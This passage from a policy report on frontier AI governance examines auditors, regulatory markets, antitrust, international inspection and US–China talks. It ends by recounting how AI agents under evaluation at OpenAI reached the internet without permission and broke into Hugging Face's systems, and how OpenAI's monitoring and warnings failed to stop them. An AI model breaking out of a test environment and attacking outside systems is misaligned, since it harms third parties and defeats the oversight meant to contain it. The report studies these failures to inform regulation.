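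Altman made the same pledge on evaluators. Elon Musk also supported Amodei, but said research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead hold back new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A developer that only held back abilities from the public would still be racing, because it could use the unreleased model to build the next one. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones, and it wants Congress to make every developer wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic exempts safety work from its 14-day rule and decides what qualifies.

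Employees can also reveal whether a company is keeping its promises. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet illegal. They asked for an anonymous way to report concerns to boards and regulators, and for protection from retaliation if they went public after other channels failed.

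Staff can also make racing more expensive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then usually become much more interested in those practices. In the example, A would stop racing against a slower rival if racing cost it more than $11 billion in lost talent. Employees may not use their power that way, since OpenAI's staff used theirs to bring back Altman.

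### The antitrust obstacle

Firms could also agree to slow down together. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities should pause and notify other developers, which would then pause related work.

American antitrust law makes such a pact risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and lawyers at Holland & Knight warn that a pact to slow down could look like an agreement to restrict output or innovation. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. A safety motive may not help. In 1978 an engineering society argued that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe structures, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would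 need government support.

The rule makes sense because outsiders cannot tell a company's motive just from its support for a joint slowdown. The two firms in the example want one because it reduces the risk of catastrophe, but members of an ordinary cartel could also profit by agreeing to spend less on research. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that Amodei's plan would protect established companies from newcomers. Developers would face less legal risk by sharing test results and safety methods than by agreeing on a speed limit.

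Companies can also lobby together for a law that slows all of them. The Supreme Court has treated such joint lobbying as lawful since 1961. Unlike a voluntary pact, a law would bind developers that didn't agree to it. In November Amodei proposed a law that would let regulators block training and internal use as well as release. He also wrote that a federal law should mainly set minimum standards that states could exceed. But Anthropic had earlier shared a draft bill with Congress that, according to Calvin, would have displaced significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the executive to block a model. Developers can help legislators understand what a slowdown would involve, but they should not decide how much risk everyone else has to accept.

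## Can private auditors or an industry body do the regulating?

Most governments lack the staff to check frontier models, and developers have too much at stake to be trusted to check themselves. Private specialists could do some of this work, and developers already hire a few. The companies behind the White House Accord have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December. But private audits amount to regulation only if someone has to act on the findings.

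### Three ways to use private regulators

Under Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's plan for regulatory markets, the government would first set the result it wants. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) gives the example that an AI model should not make it easier for a terrorist group to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. The government would then license several private regulators to work out how to test for this and what developers must do to comply. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators and stay in good standing with it or face penalties. Because the regulators would compete for clients, they would have a reason to invest in better and cheaper tests.

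Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes a voluntary scheme for developers. A private body would audit each member once a year and certify those that met its standards. Nobody could sue a certified developer in tort over a customer's misuse of its model, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The developer would remain liable for harm from its own use of a model, including an attack by agents that escaped from its tests.

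A self-regulatory organisation is an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members, usually under a public supervisor. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does this for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, must approve FINRA's rules. FINRA enforces those rules, while the SEC enforces securities law.

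| | Regulatory market | Ball's plan | FINRA-style body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules? | Government sets outcomes; private regulators set technical requirements | Private bodies, with few government instructions | The industry body, with the supervisor's approval |
| Who pays? | Each developer pays the regulator it chooses | Probably each developer, through fees to its certifier | Member firms |
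| Who can dismiss whom? | Government can revoke a regulator's licence; developers can switch regulators | A government commission can revoke a certifier's licence; a certifier can drop a developer; a developer can leave | The body can expel a member; the supervisor can remove the body's directors for serious misconduct |
| What happens after a failure? | The regulator may lose its licence, and its clients must find another | A negligent certifier may lose its licence, and all its clients then lose their legal protection | The body can punish the member, and the supervisor can punish either |

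### Would losing a licence be a real threat?

Hadfield accepts that her plan depends entirely on how well the government oversees the private regulators. She thinks officials would find this easier than overseeing developers, because they can judge a result without knowing the best way to achieve it. She also argues that private regulators are probably no more likely to be captured than public ones, and perhaps less likely, because a private regulator that failed to achieve the required results would lose its licence and all its clients.

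How well that threat works depends on how many clients the regulator has. Suppose it has 100 clients of equal value, and one threatens to leave unless the regulator approves an unsafe model. Refusing would cost the regulator 1% of its income, while approving the model would put all of its income at risk. If it cares only about money, it will refuse if it thinks the chance that the government will find out and revoke its licence is above 1%. A regulator with only two clients would lose half its income by refusing, so it would refuse only if it thought that chance was above 50%.

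Only a handful of developers build frontier AI. If three regulators shared six developers equally, each would have two clients. Adding more regulators would give developers more choice but make each regulator more dependent on any one client.

The government would also struggle to find out which regulators were careless. With self-driving cars, another of Hadfield's examples, it could count accidents and compare regulators within a year or two, but catastrophes are too rare for that. Suppose a careful regulator's clients together have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a careless regulator's clients have twice that chance. After ten years, the careful regulator would have a 99% chance of a clean record and the careless one a 98% chance. Officials would have to judge the regulators' tests instead of their results, which takes much of the technical skill that the plan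 was meant to let them do without.

Ball has a different answer to lax regulators. If a certifier lost its licence, all its clients would lose their protection from lawsuits, so a careful developer would have reason to avoid a certifier known for leniency. He calls this a blunt instrument. With only two or three certifiers, it might be unusable, because revoking one licence could remove the protection of half the industry.

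Accounting has had a similar problem. Arthur Andersen, one of the five firms that audited most large American companies, collapsed in 2002 after prosecutors charged it over its work for the energy company Enron. In 2005, KPMG, one of the remaining four, admitted to selling fraudulent tax shelters. It paid $456 million and avoided a trial, and many observers thought prosecutors feared losing another large firm.

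Joining is voluntary under Ball's plan, unlike in Hadfield's regulatory market, so developers also need a reason to join. The developer in the earlier liability example expected to lose only $50 million a year to lawsuits, because it could not pay for a catastrophe in full. If all of the harm came from misuse, Ball's protection would save it that $50 million. It would therefore turn down a certificate that required the $100 million security measure, even though society would gain from the measure. Ball also expects a certificate to help developers win corporate customers, and the developer would join if those sales were worth more than another $50 million a year.

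### What California and Illinois have enacted

On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors. One of them, SB 813, originally resembled Ball's plan. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote the plan, sponsored the bill. An early draft would have required courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the person suing proved otherwise, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

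Legislators later removed that protection. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. It also lets developers operate in California without an audit. A developer may still want one to impress a customer or a jury, but it gets much less in return than Ball intended.

SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office. The state's Government Operations Agency then has until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". Each applicant will propose its own tests and methods. The agency must also set up procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, for instance over conflicts of interest or false statements in its reports. An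 auditor may charge the developer "reasonable market rates", but the fee cannot depend on the result. A developer that dislikes the result can still hire a different auditor next time.

The companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The state agency estimated that running an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year (Senate Committee on Appropriations, *AB 1405*, 2025). The upper figure equals the annual budget of CAISI, the federal testing center.

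California started with auditors because attempts to require audits had repeatedly failed. SB 53, the state's frontier safety law, included annual audits in one draft but not in its final version. In a letter opposing AB 1405, four business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and said it had no standard procedures or rules of conduct. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *SB 813* (2026), treated this as a likely reason the attempts failed. The groups were largely right about the field, though they had an obvious interest in avoiding audits. If California builds a credible list of auditors, opponents of a future requirement will find that argument harder to make.

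Illinois, by contrast, required the audits first. Under SB 315, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028. The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs and must report its methods, its conflicts of interest and any significant failure to comply. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency can obtain the full report, and the public gets a summary.

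An Illinois auditor mainly checks whether the developer has obeyed the law and followed its own safety framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. The law also lets the developer choose its auditor, and, as Bullock noted, no agency has explicit power to decide who is competent. California's list of approved auditors could help, because a developer could meet its Illinois duty by hiring one of them. The federal FRONTIER Act would combine Illinois's audit requirement with California's approval of auditors by requiring the largest developers to use licensed verification bodies.

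### A FINRA for AI

In July 2026, after developers complained about the White House's improvised restrictions on their models, the administration began considering a national industry body. Eastland and Cook reported in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan. The body would vet models and report to the SEC, with AI companies and Wall Street firms helping to set its standards. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, had published a broadly similar plan that week, and the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised it.

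Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the administration's plan, but Trump had not yet seen it. On 23 July, three experts wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the industry and the administration could soon agree on a body of this kind. The Accord that Trump signed in September did not create one, but the Super Intelligence Force could still recommend one in its report.

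A supervised industry body could draw on developers' knowledge of their models, which is greater than officials', and use developers' fees to pay for staff that Congress will not fund. It could also pass safety information between competitors, which risk breaking antitrust law if they share it directly.

But FINRA has thousands of members, so no one firm can easily dominate it. In an AI body, five or six developers would write the rules for themselves and for any newcomer. The SEC would have to approve those rules, but its staff specialise in securities and would rely heavily on the developers to explain them. And after *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president can probably dismiss the SEC's commissioners at will, so a private body under the SEC would not be safe from political capture either.

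The body might also be unable to act quickly on its own. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit held that FINRA probably could not expel a broker before the SEC could review the decision, because private bodies may use government power only under government supervision. If courts applied the same rule to AI, the body could not immediately bar a developer from the market unless the SEC agreed.

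FINRA's record is mixed. Between 2003 and 2005, at least five sources gave it or its predecessor credible warnings that the financier Allen Stanford was selling fraudulent certificates of deposit, according to a review FINRA published in 2009. FINRA did not uncover the $7 billion fraud, but the SEC, whose examiners had suspected a Ponzi scheme since 1997, did not sue Stanford until 2009. The case is weak evidence that a public regulator would have done better, and it more strongly suggests that a public supervisor may fail to catch what an industry body misses. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory organisations in AI but rejects them as a substitute for public oversight.

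### When factories could not choose their auditors

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides unusually direct evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor. Gujarat required polluting factories to choose and pay private auditors, who measured the factories' emissions and reported to the state regulator.

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described the two-year experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They worked with the regulator and 473 factories. About half kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers made several changes:

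- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent independent technical staff to repeat some of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many reported readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

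The factories under the new rules also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much emissions varied between factories). Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations. Honest audits probably would have reduced pollution much less if the regulator had been unwilling to punish violators.

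The researchers introduced the main changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. A government that copied only the random assignment might get a much smaller effect.

### When banks could

Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest to Gujarat's old auditors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's to rate them. A bank that didn't like the rating it expected from one agency could go to another.

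Moody's gave its top rating, AAA, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007, according to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011). Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. The conflict of interest was part of the reason, but the agencies' models also gave too little weight to the possibility that house prices would fall nationwide, an error an honest analyst could have made too.

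More competition did not solve the problem. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), the economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied corporate bonds during the rise of a third agency, Fitch. As Fitch gained market share, its two larger rivals gave more favourable ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting default. This is a warning for regulatory markets, where private regulators would also compete for business from the companies they judge. Under Hadfield's proposal, the government would check the regulators' results and revoke the licences of bad ones. But the SEC officially recognised the three big rating agencies before the crisis, and all of them kept that recognition afterwards.

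In 2010, the US Senate voted to have a board assign credit rating agencies to complex securities, much as the researchers assigned auditors in Gujarat. The final Dodd-Frank law required the SEC to study the idea first, and the SEC never adopted it.

### Few auditors and no agreed tests

Gujarat's changes to how auditors are assigned and paid should work fairly well for frontier AI. If a public body assigned the auditors and paid them from a common fund, a developer could not threaten to hire a different one, even if each auditor had only two clients. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic itself suggested pooled funding in June so that evaluators would not depend financially on any one developer. California and Illinois have so far kept the system that failed in Gujarat, in which the company chooses and pays its auditor.

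A common fund would have to cover access to AI models as well as fees. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of access, which OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office. The model METR used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Even a non-profit may therefore depend heavily on the company it is investigating, though this does not show that METR softened its findings.

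Random assignment would also have drawbacks. An auditor needs weeks to learn how a developer's systems work, and regular rotation would waste some of that knowledge. There are so few qualified auditors that it might be hard to find one that had not recently worked for the developer or a competitor.

The repeat measurements would be much harder to copy in AI audits. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit. When two auditors test whether a model could help someone build a weapon, they may get different answers because one wrote better prompts. There is also no agreed score above which a model is too dangerous. Without such a limit, a supervisor cannot easily tell a dishonest report from an honest disagreement, and cannot pay auditors for accuracy. On questions like these, AI auditors are closer to the rating agencies, which had to estimate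 the chance of a disaster with little data on similar events.

Other questions are easier to audit, such as whether a developer ran the tests it promised, whether it reported incidents on time, and who has access to the model weights. A second auditor should usually get the same answers. Mandatory audits could start with these questions, as Illinois's largely do, while researchers develop better tests for dangerous abilities.

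Someone would still have to repeat a sample of the auditors' work, and CAISI is the obvious candidate in the United States. The computing for 25 investigations like METR's, at $400,000 each, would use CAISI's whole annual budget and leave nothing for staff.

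## What can international bodies reach that states cannot?

CAISI could repeat an auditor's tests on an American model, but it could not inspect a data centre in China or demand records from a developer in Paris. Yet a stolen model or an escaped agent can cause harm anywhere with an internet connection.

### Why one careful country is not enough

In 2026 Australia said that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australian voters had no say in the American rules under which OpenAI built and tested its agents.

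Strict national rules can also push work abroad. If a developer rents chips in another country and trains its model there, the first country loses the business and is no safer. Moving a giant training run is slow because few places have enough chips and electricity, but a developer can consider the rules when deciding where to build next.

A government may also avoid restraining its own developers because it fears that rival governments won't restrain theirs. In the earlier example of two firms racing for a market, both would have done better if both had slowed down. Congress can fine whichever firm races if both are American, but no legislature has authority over both an American firm and a Chinese one. Each government then needs some way to check on the other and respond to cheating.

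International cooperation is expensive and slow, so it makes sense to save it for tasks that need it. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* proposes four tests:

- **Cross-border harm:** would one country's failure hurt people in others?
- **Regulatory arbitrage:** could a company avoid the rule by moving?
- **Uneven capacity:** do some countries lack the staff or money to do the job alone?
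- **Interoperability:** would the job go better if countries used the same methods?

Incident monitoring does well on these tests because an agent that escapes in one country can attack another, most countries have few people who could investigate, and reports are easier to compare if everyone records the same facts. The paper also finds strong benefits in internationalising model evaluations, risk management protocols, oversight of companies that supply computing power, and methods for tracing the origin of content.

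It finds lower or mixed benefits for data privacy, data provenance, bias mitigation and chip distribution. The result for bias is easy to understand, because an unfair hiring system mostly harms applicants in the country where the employer uses it. The result for chips is more surprising, because the most ambitious plans for international control depend on chips. The benefit is probably limited because the few countries that control the supply of advanced chips can already restrict it without a treaty.

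The tests measure what countries would gain from cooperating, which may differ from what they will accept. The United States and China might both gain from inspecting each other's training runs but still prefer to keep their own runs secret.

### From shared science to binding promises

International bodies range from panels that only advise to agreements that could cut off a country's chips:

| Model | What it adds | Who can frustrate it |
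|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | A shared account of the evidence | Developers that withhold data; governments that ignore the report |
| Network of testing institutes | Common methods and joint tests | Developers, unless a member's own law makes them cooperate |
| Convention | Legal duties on the states that ratify it | Any state that stays out |
| Inspectorate | On-site checks that states are keeping their promises | Any state that refuses or expels the inspectors |
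| Chips-for-safeguards agreement | A penalty for refusing inspection | States that make their own chips; suppliers that sell anyway |

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel must write a yearly report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, and it may not deal with military AI. The report could give governments that disagree about what to do a shared set of facts. But companies hold much of the best evidence about frontier models, and the panel has no power to demand it.

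Testing institutes can produce evidence of their own. Nine countries and the EU formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. China was not among the founding members. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. They test models together and compare methods, which should help with the disagreements between auditors described earlier. But joining the network gives an institute no new authority. The UK institute needs a developer's consent to test a model, whereas the EU's AI Office can require access.

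The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, has gone further and written a treaty. Its Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires states to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These duties cover public bodies and companies acting for them. For other companies, each state may choose how to meet the treaty's aims. The treaty excludes national defence and most research before release, and it lets states exempt activities that protect national security. It would therefore have done little about the Pentagon's plans for Claude or an agent that escaped during a test.

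The convention takes effect three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council members. The EU, the UK and the United States all signed on the first day, but no signatory ratified it in the first year. Signing does not bind the United States, where ratifying a treaty normally requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. States that do ratify must report to a conference of the other parties, but they face no inspectors or fines.

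### What an inspector could learn from a chip

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes four institutions that would add real enforcement. IAEA stands for the International Atomic Energy Agency and NPT for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. His plan begins with rules in each country. Developers would notify their government before a large training run, protect the model's weights, report how they use big data centres and share safety tests before release. Eventually, they might need a regulator's approval before each such run.

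An International AI Agency would then harmonise and monitor these national systems. Like the International Atomic Energy Agency, it would spread the technology's benefits and check for misuse. Belfield expects it to grow out of the network of institutes, first by running evaluations and later by trying out data-centre inspections.

A Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to let the inspectors in, because a state without a certified system of regulation could not import advanced chips. The last institution Belfield proposes is a partnership in which the United States, its allies and companies would train frontier models together at secure sites. He argues that this partnership would be safer and more legitimate than separate projects run by large companies or single states.

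This plan is at least plausible because so few companies can make chips. According to Belfield, the goods with both civilian and military uses that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

Suppose a treaty requires every government to declare training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the FRONTIER Act would apply. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, completes roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so a run of that size would take 30,000 of them about 96 days.

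Suppose a registry lists 100,000 chips at a data centre, but the data centre's owner has secretly moved 30,000 of them elsewhere. An inspector who picks ten serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips has a 97% chance of finding at least one missing.

Counting chips doesn't show how they are being used. Belfield describes a proposal to send randomly chosen chips a cryptographic challenge, a puzzle that an idle chip can answer quickly. A late answer may mean the chip is busy with an undeclared training run. The inspector learns only that the chip is in use, which protects trade secrets. But a chip serving ordinary customers would be busy too, so inspectors would also need usage records.

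These checks become weaker if developers can train equally capable models with less computation. If training took a tenth as much, a developer would need only 3,000 hidden chips, and the inspector would have to check about 100 chips to have a 95% chance of catching the owner. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling after large gains in efficiency, or if developers could spread training across many small sites. Accounting for every chip also wouldn't tell an inspector whether the resulting model is safe.

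A treaty can also measure the wrong thing. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* gives the example of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle, so it did not count as being in orbit. The two superpowers agreed on better wording in 1979. A developer could similarly try to stay under a computing threshold by splitting one large training run into several smaller ones.

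### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The atomic agency's record supports both sides of the argument. Its inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites in the 1980s but missed a large secret programme, which was discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then drafted an agreement giving inspectors wider access, but signing it is voluntary. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb four years later.

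President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Alliances and American pressure explain part of the difference, but international inspections also made it harder for a government to build a bomb without its neighbours finding out.

AI is harder to inspect than nuclear weapons. A government that steals a bomb's design still needs uranium or plutonium to build it, but one that steals a model's weights needs only enough chips to run the model. An inspector might be able to rule out a large secret training run but could hardly rule out a secret copy of the weights.

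The other difference is political. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, and those five accept inspections only where they choose to, so the inspectors mainly watch other countries. For frontier AI, the countries that most need inspecting are the United States and China. When a state breaks its promises, the atomic agency reports it to the UN Security Council, where both are among the five countries with a veto.

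### Washington and Beijing start talking

Biden's officials met Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The Trump administration held its first AI dialogue with China in September 2026 (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. At their summit in Washington that week, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to continue the dialogue. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

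On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there had been technical conversations but "we don't have anything to announce" (IANS, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*, 2026).

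Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Back in Washington, Trump announced that they would create "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what they would contain or give a timetable. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions, which is broader than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this commitment. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

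It is uncertain whether the dialogue due by November took place. On 24 November, five days after the presidents met, 财新网's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as scheduled for that month. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網, reported that the two sides had confirmed the 27th, which shows only that they planned to meet.

The incident channel is the most practical part of these talks. If an American developer's agents broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing would have no quick way to tell an accident from an attack. The China specialist Paul Triolo told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system that makes its companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree which incidents to share, and would probably need technical staff to handle them. Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act, so the reports that frontier safety law requires from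 developers still go to states such as California.

Even a good reporting law cannot make a company report what it has not noticed. For example, until OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, American officials could not have told Beijing whose agents were responsible.

Chinese negotiators seem to want common rules on AI risk as well as a telephone line. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists a shared definition of major risk, deadlines for reporting incidents and consequences for failing to report them. Jerry McNerney, who wrote California's auditor law, told the account that the state could try out cooperation first. It could share methods informally, but the US Constitution bars states from making agreements with foreign powers without Congress's consent.

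Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's government objected (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The United States also signed an agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. Asked about the agreement, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman criticised closed and exclusive groups (曾, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, 2026).

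These disputes are a serious problem for Belfield's bargain, which works only if a country that accepts inspection gets chips in return. If China expects the United States to withhold the best chips anyway, it has little reason to let inspectors in. The offer also loses value as China learns to make its own chips. Bessent has spoken of a "paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200, although he thinks Chinese chipmakers are many years behind.

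### Who would control the inspectors?

No state has to join an international body, and a powerful state can damage one by leaving. After the United States announced it would leave the World Health Organization, the agency cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth. An international AI agency would depend even more on the United States, because it would need American chip records and intelligence as well as American money. Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

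A powerful member can also stay in an agency and try to remove its leaders. In 2002 the United States campaigned to remove José Bustani, the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose inspections Belfield cites as rigorous. American officials accused him of mismanagement. Bustani said they objected to his efforts to bring Iraq under the organisation's inspections while Washington was preparing for war. Members voted 48 to 7 to dismiss him, with 43 abstaining, and an international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. The motive remains disputed, but the case shows that the head of an international inspectorate can be as vulnerable to an American president as an FTC commissioner now is.

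International inspectors also depend on member states for intelligence. In March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council that documents the United States had given it about alleged Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger were forged. Its staff had the skill to expose the false claim, but this did not prevent the invasion, which began less than two weeks later.

Companies can gain influence in international bodies through small member states. A Virginia-based company runs the Marshall Islands' shipping registry, and the company's staff have sat in the country's delegation to the International Maritime Organization, the UN body that regulates shipping. An AI developer could make a similar arrangement with a country that wanted its data centres.

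Voters would find it hard to correct an international body's decisions. An American who disliked what the International Atomic Energy Agency decided could vote for a different president, who would appoint a different ambassador, but that ambassador would have only one of the 35 votes on the agency's board.

### Reaching abroad without a treaty

The EU can regulate foreign developers without their governments' consent, because its AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Most developers outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it for the AI Office to deal with. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the wider pattern the "Brussels effect". Companies that want European customers follow European rules, and often find it cheaper to follow them everywhere.

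If a developer earned $20 billion a year, a fifth of it in the EU, leaving the EU would cost it $4 billion a year, so it would be foolish to leave over a $20 million compliance bill. If the EU made it protect its model's weights better, the rest of the world would probably benefit too, because the developer sells the same model everywhere. A rule that delayed the model's release would have less effect outside the EU, since the developer could still launch on time elsewhere.

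Meta did something like this in 2024, when it withheld some models from the EU because of uncertainty about European rules. Alina Polyakova, who heads the Center for European Policy Analysis, argues that EU regulation has discouraged American companies from serving European customers. That is a real drawback, but the market is large enough that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the EU's code of practice in 2025. Meta refused to sign, though the AI Act still binds it.

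Washington can also affect other countries unilaterally, and a CEPA essay argues that June's shutdown showed allied governments how much they depend on Washington. American allies might therefore want guaranteed access to the models before joining Belfield's partnership.

The EU's method spares it years of negotiation, but people outside Europe cannot vote for the legislators whose rules change the products they use. The method also gives the EU little power over a developer that sells nothing in Europe, or over a foreign army that trains a model for its own use. Europeans could still be attacked with a model from either one.

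## How did each governor respond to the same incident, and how do the six compare?

The governors have mostly faced different problems, such as a jailbreak for the White House and a contract dispute for the courts. In July 2026 they all faced the same one, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face.

### Who noticed first

The intrusion began on 11 July and lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face caught and contained it, reported it to law enforcement and told the public on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents had carried out the intrusion.

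OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, eight days after the intrusion began. Staff linked the alert to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). Willison adds that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that they no longer worked (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026).

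The developer could have noticed sooner. In late May, more than six weeks before the intrusion, one of its teams saw agents reach the internet without permission. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. On 5 July the security team opened an incident after an outage and fixed the immediate problem. But the people leading the response did not understand what the agents had been doing, and the tests resumed within days.

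OpenAI had the expertise to recognise the danger but lacked a reliable way to pass a warning from the people who saw it to the people who could stop the tests.

### What OpenAI changed

At first OpenAI said little. On 23 July its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident, and executives at other AI companies soon demanded details, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI promised a report, with its board's Safety and Security Committee overseeing the review. The company published the 37-page report on 26 August, 46 days after the intrusion began.

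By then it had made more practical changes than any other governor. It had paused some training and begun to require that the agents' written reasoning be monitored whenever its most capable models use tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff should stop the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company refined those monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the claim may overstate how good they are. OpenAI can also relax its monitoring rules without anyone's permission.

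METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their own 91-page analysis on the same day. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the week from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They could therefore explain how the agents had worked together, but not why the company had failed to act on the warnings in May and June. Outside investigators usually have to accept a company's terms when they need its permission to investigate.

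### What Washington did

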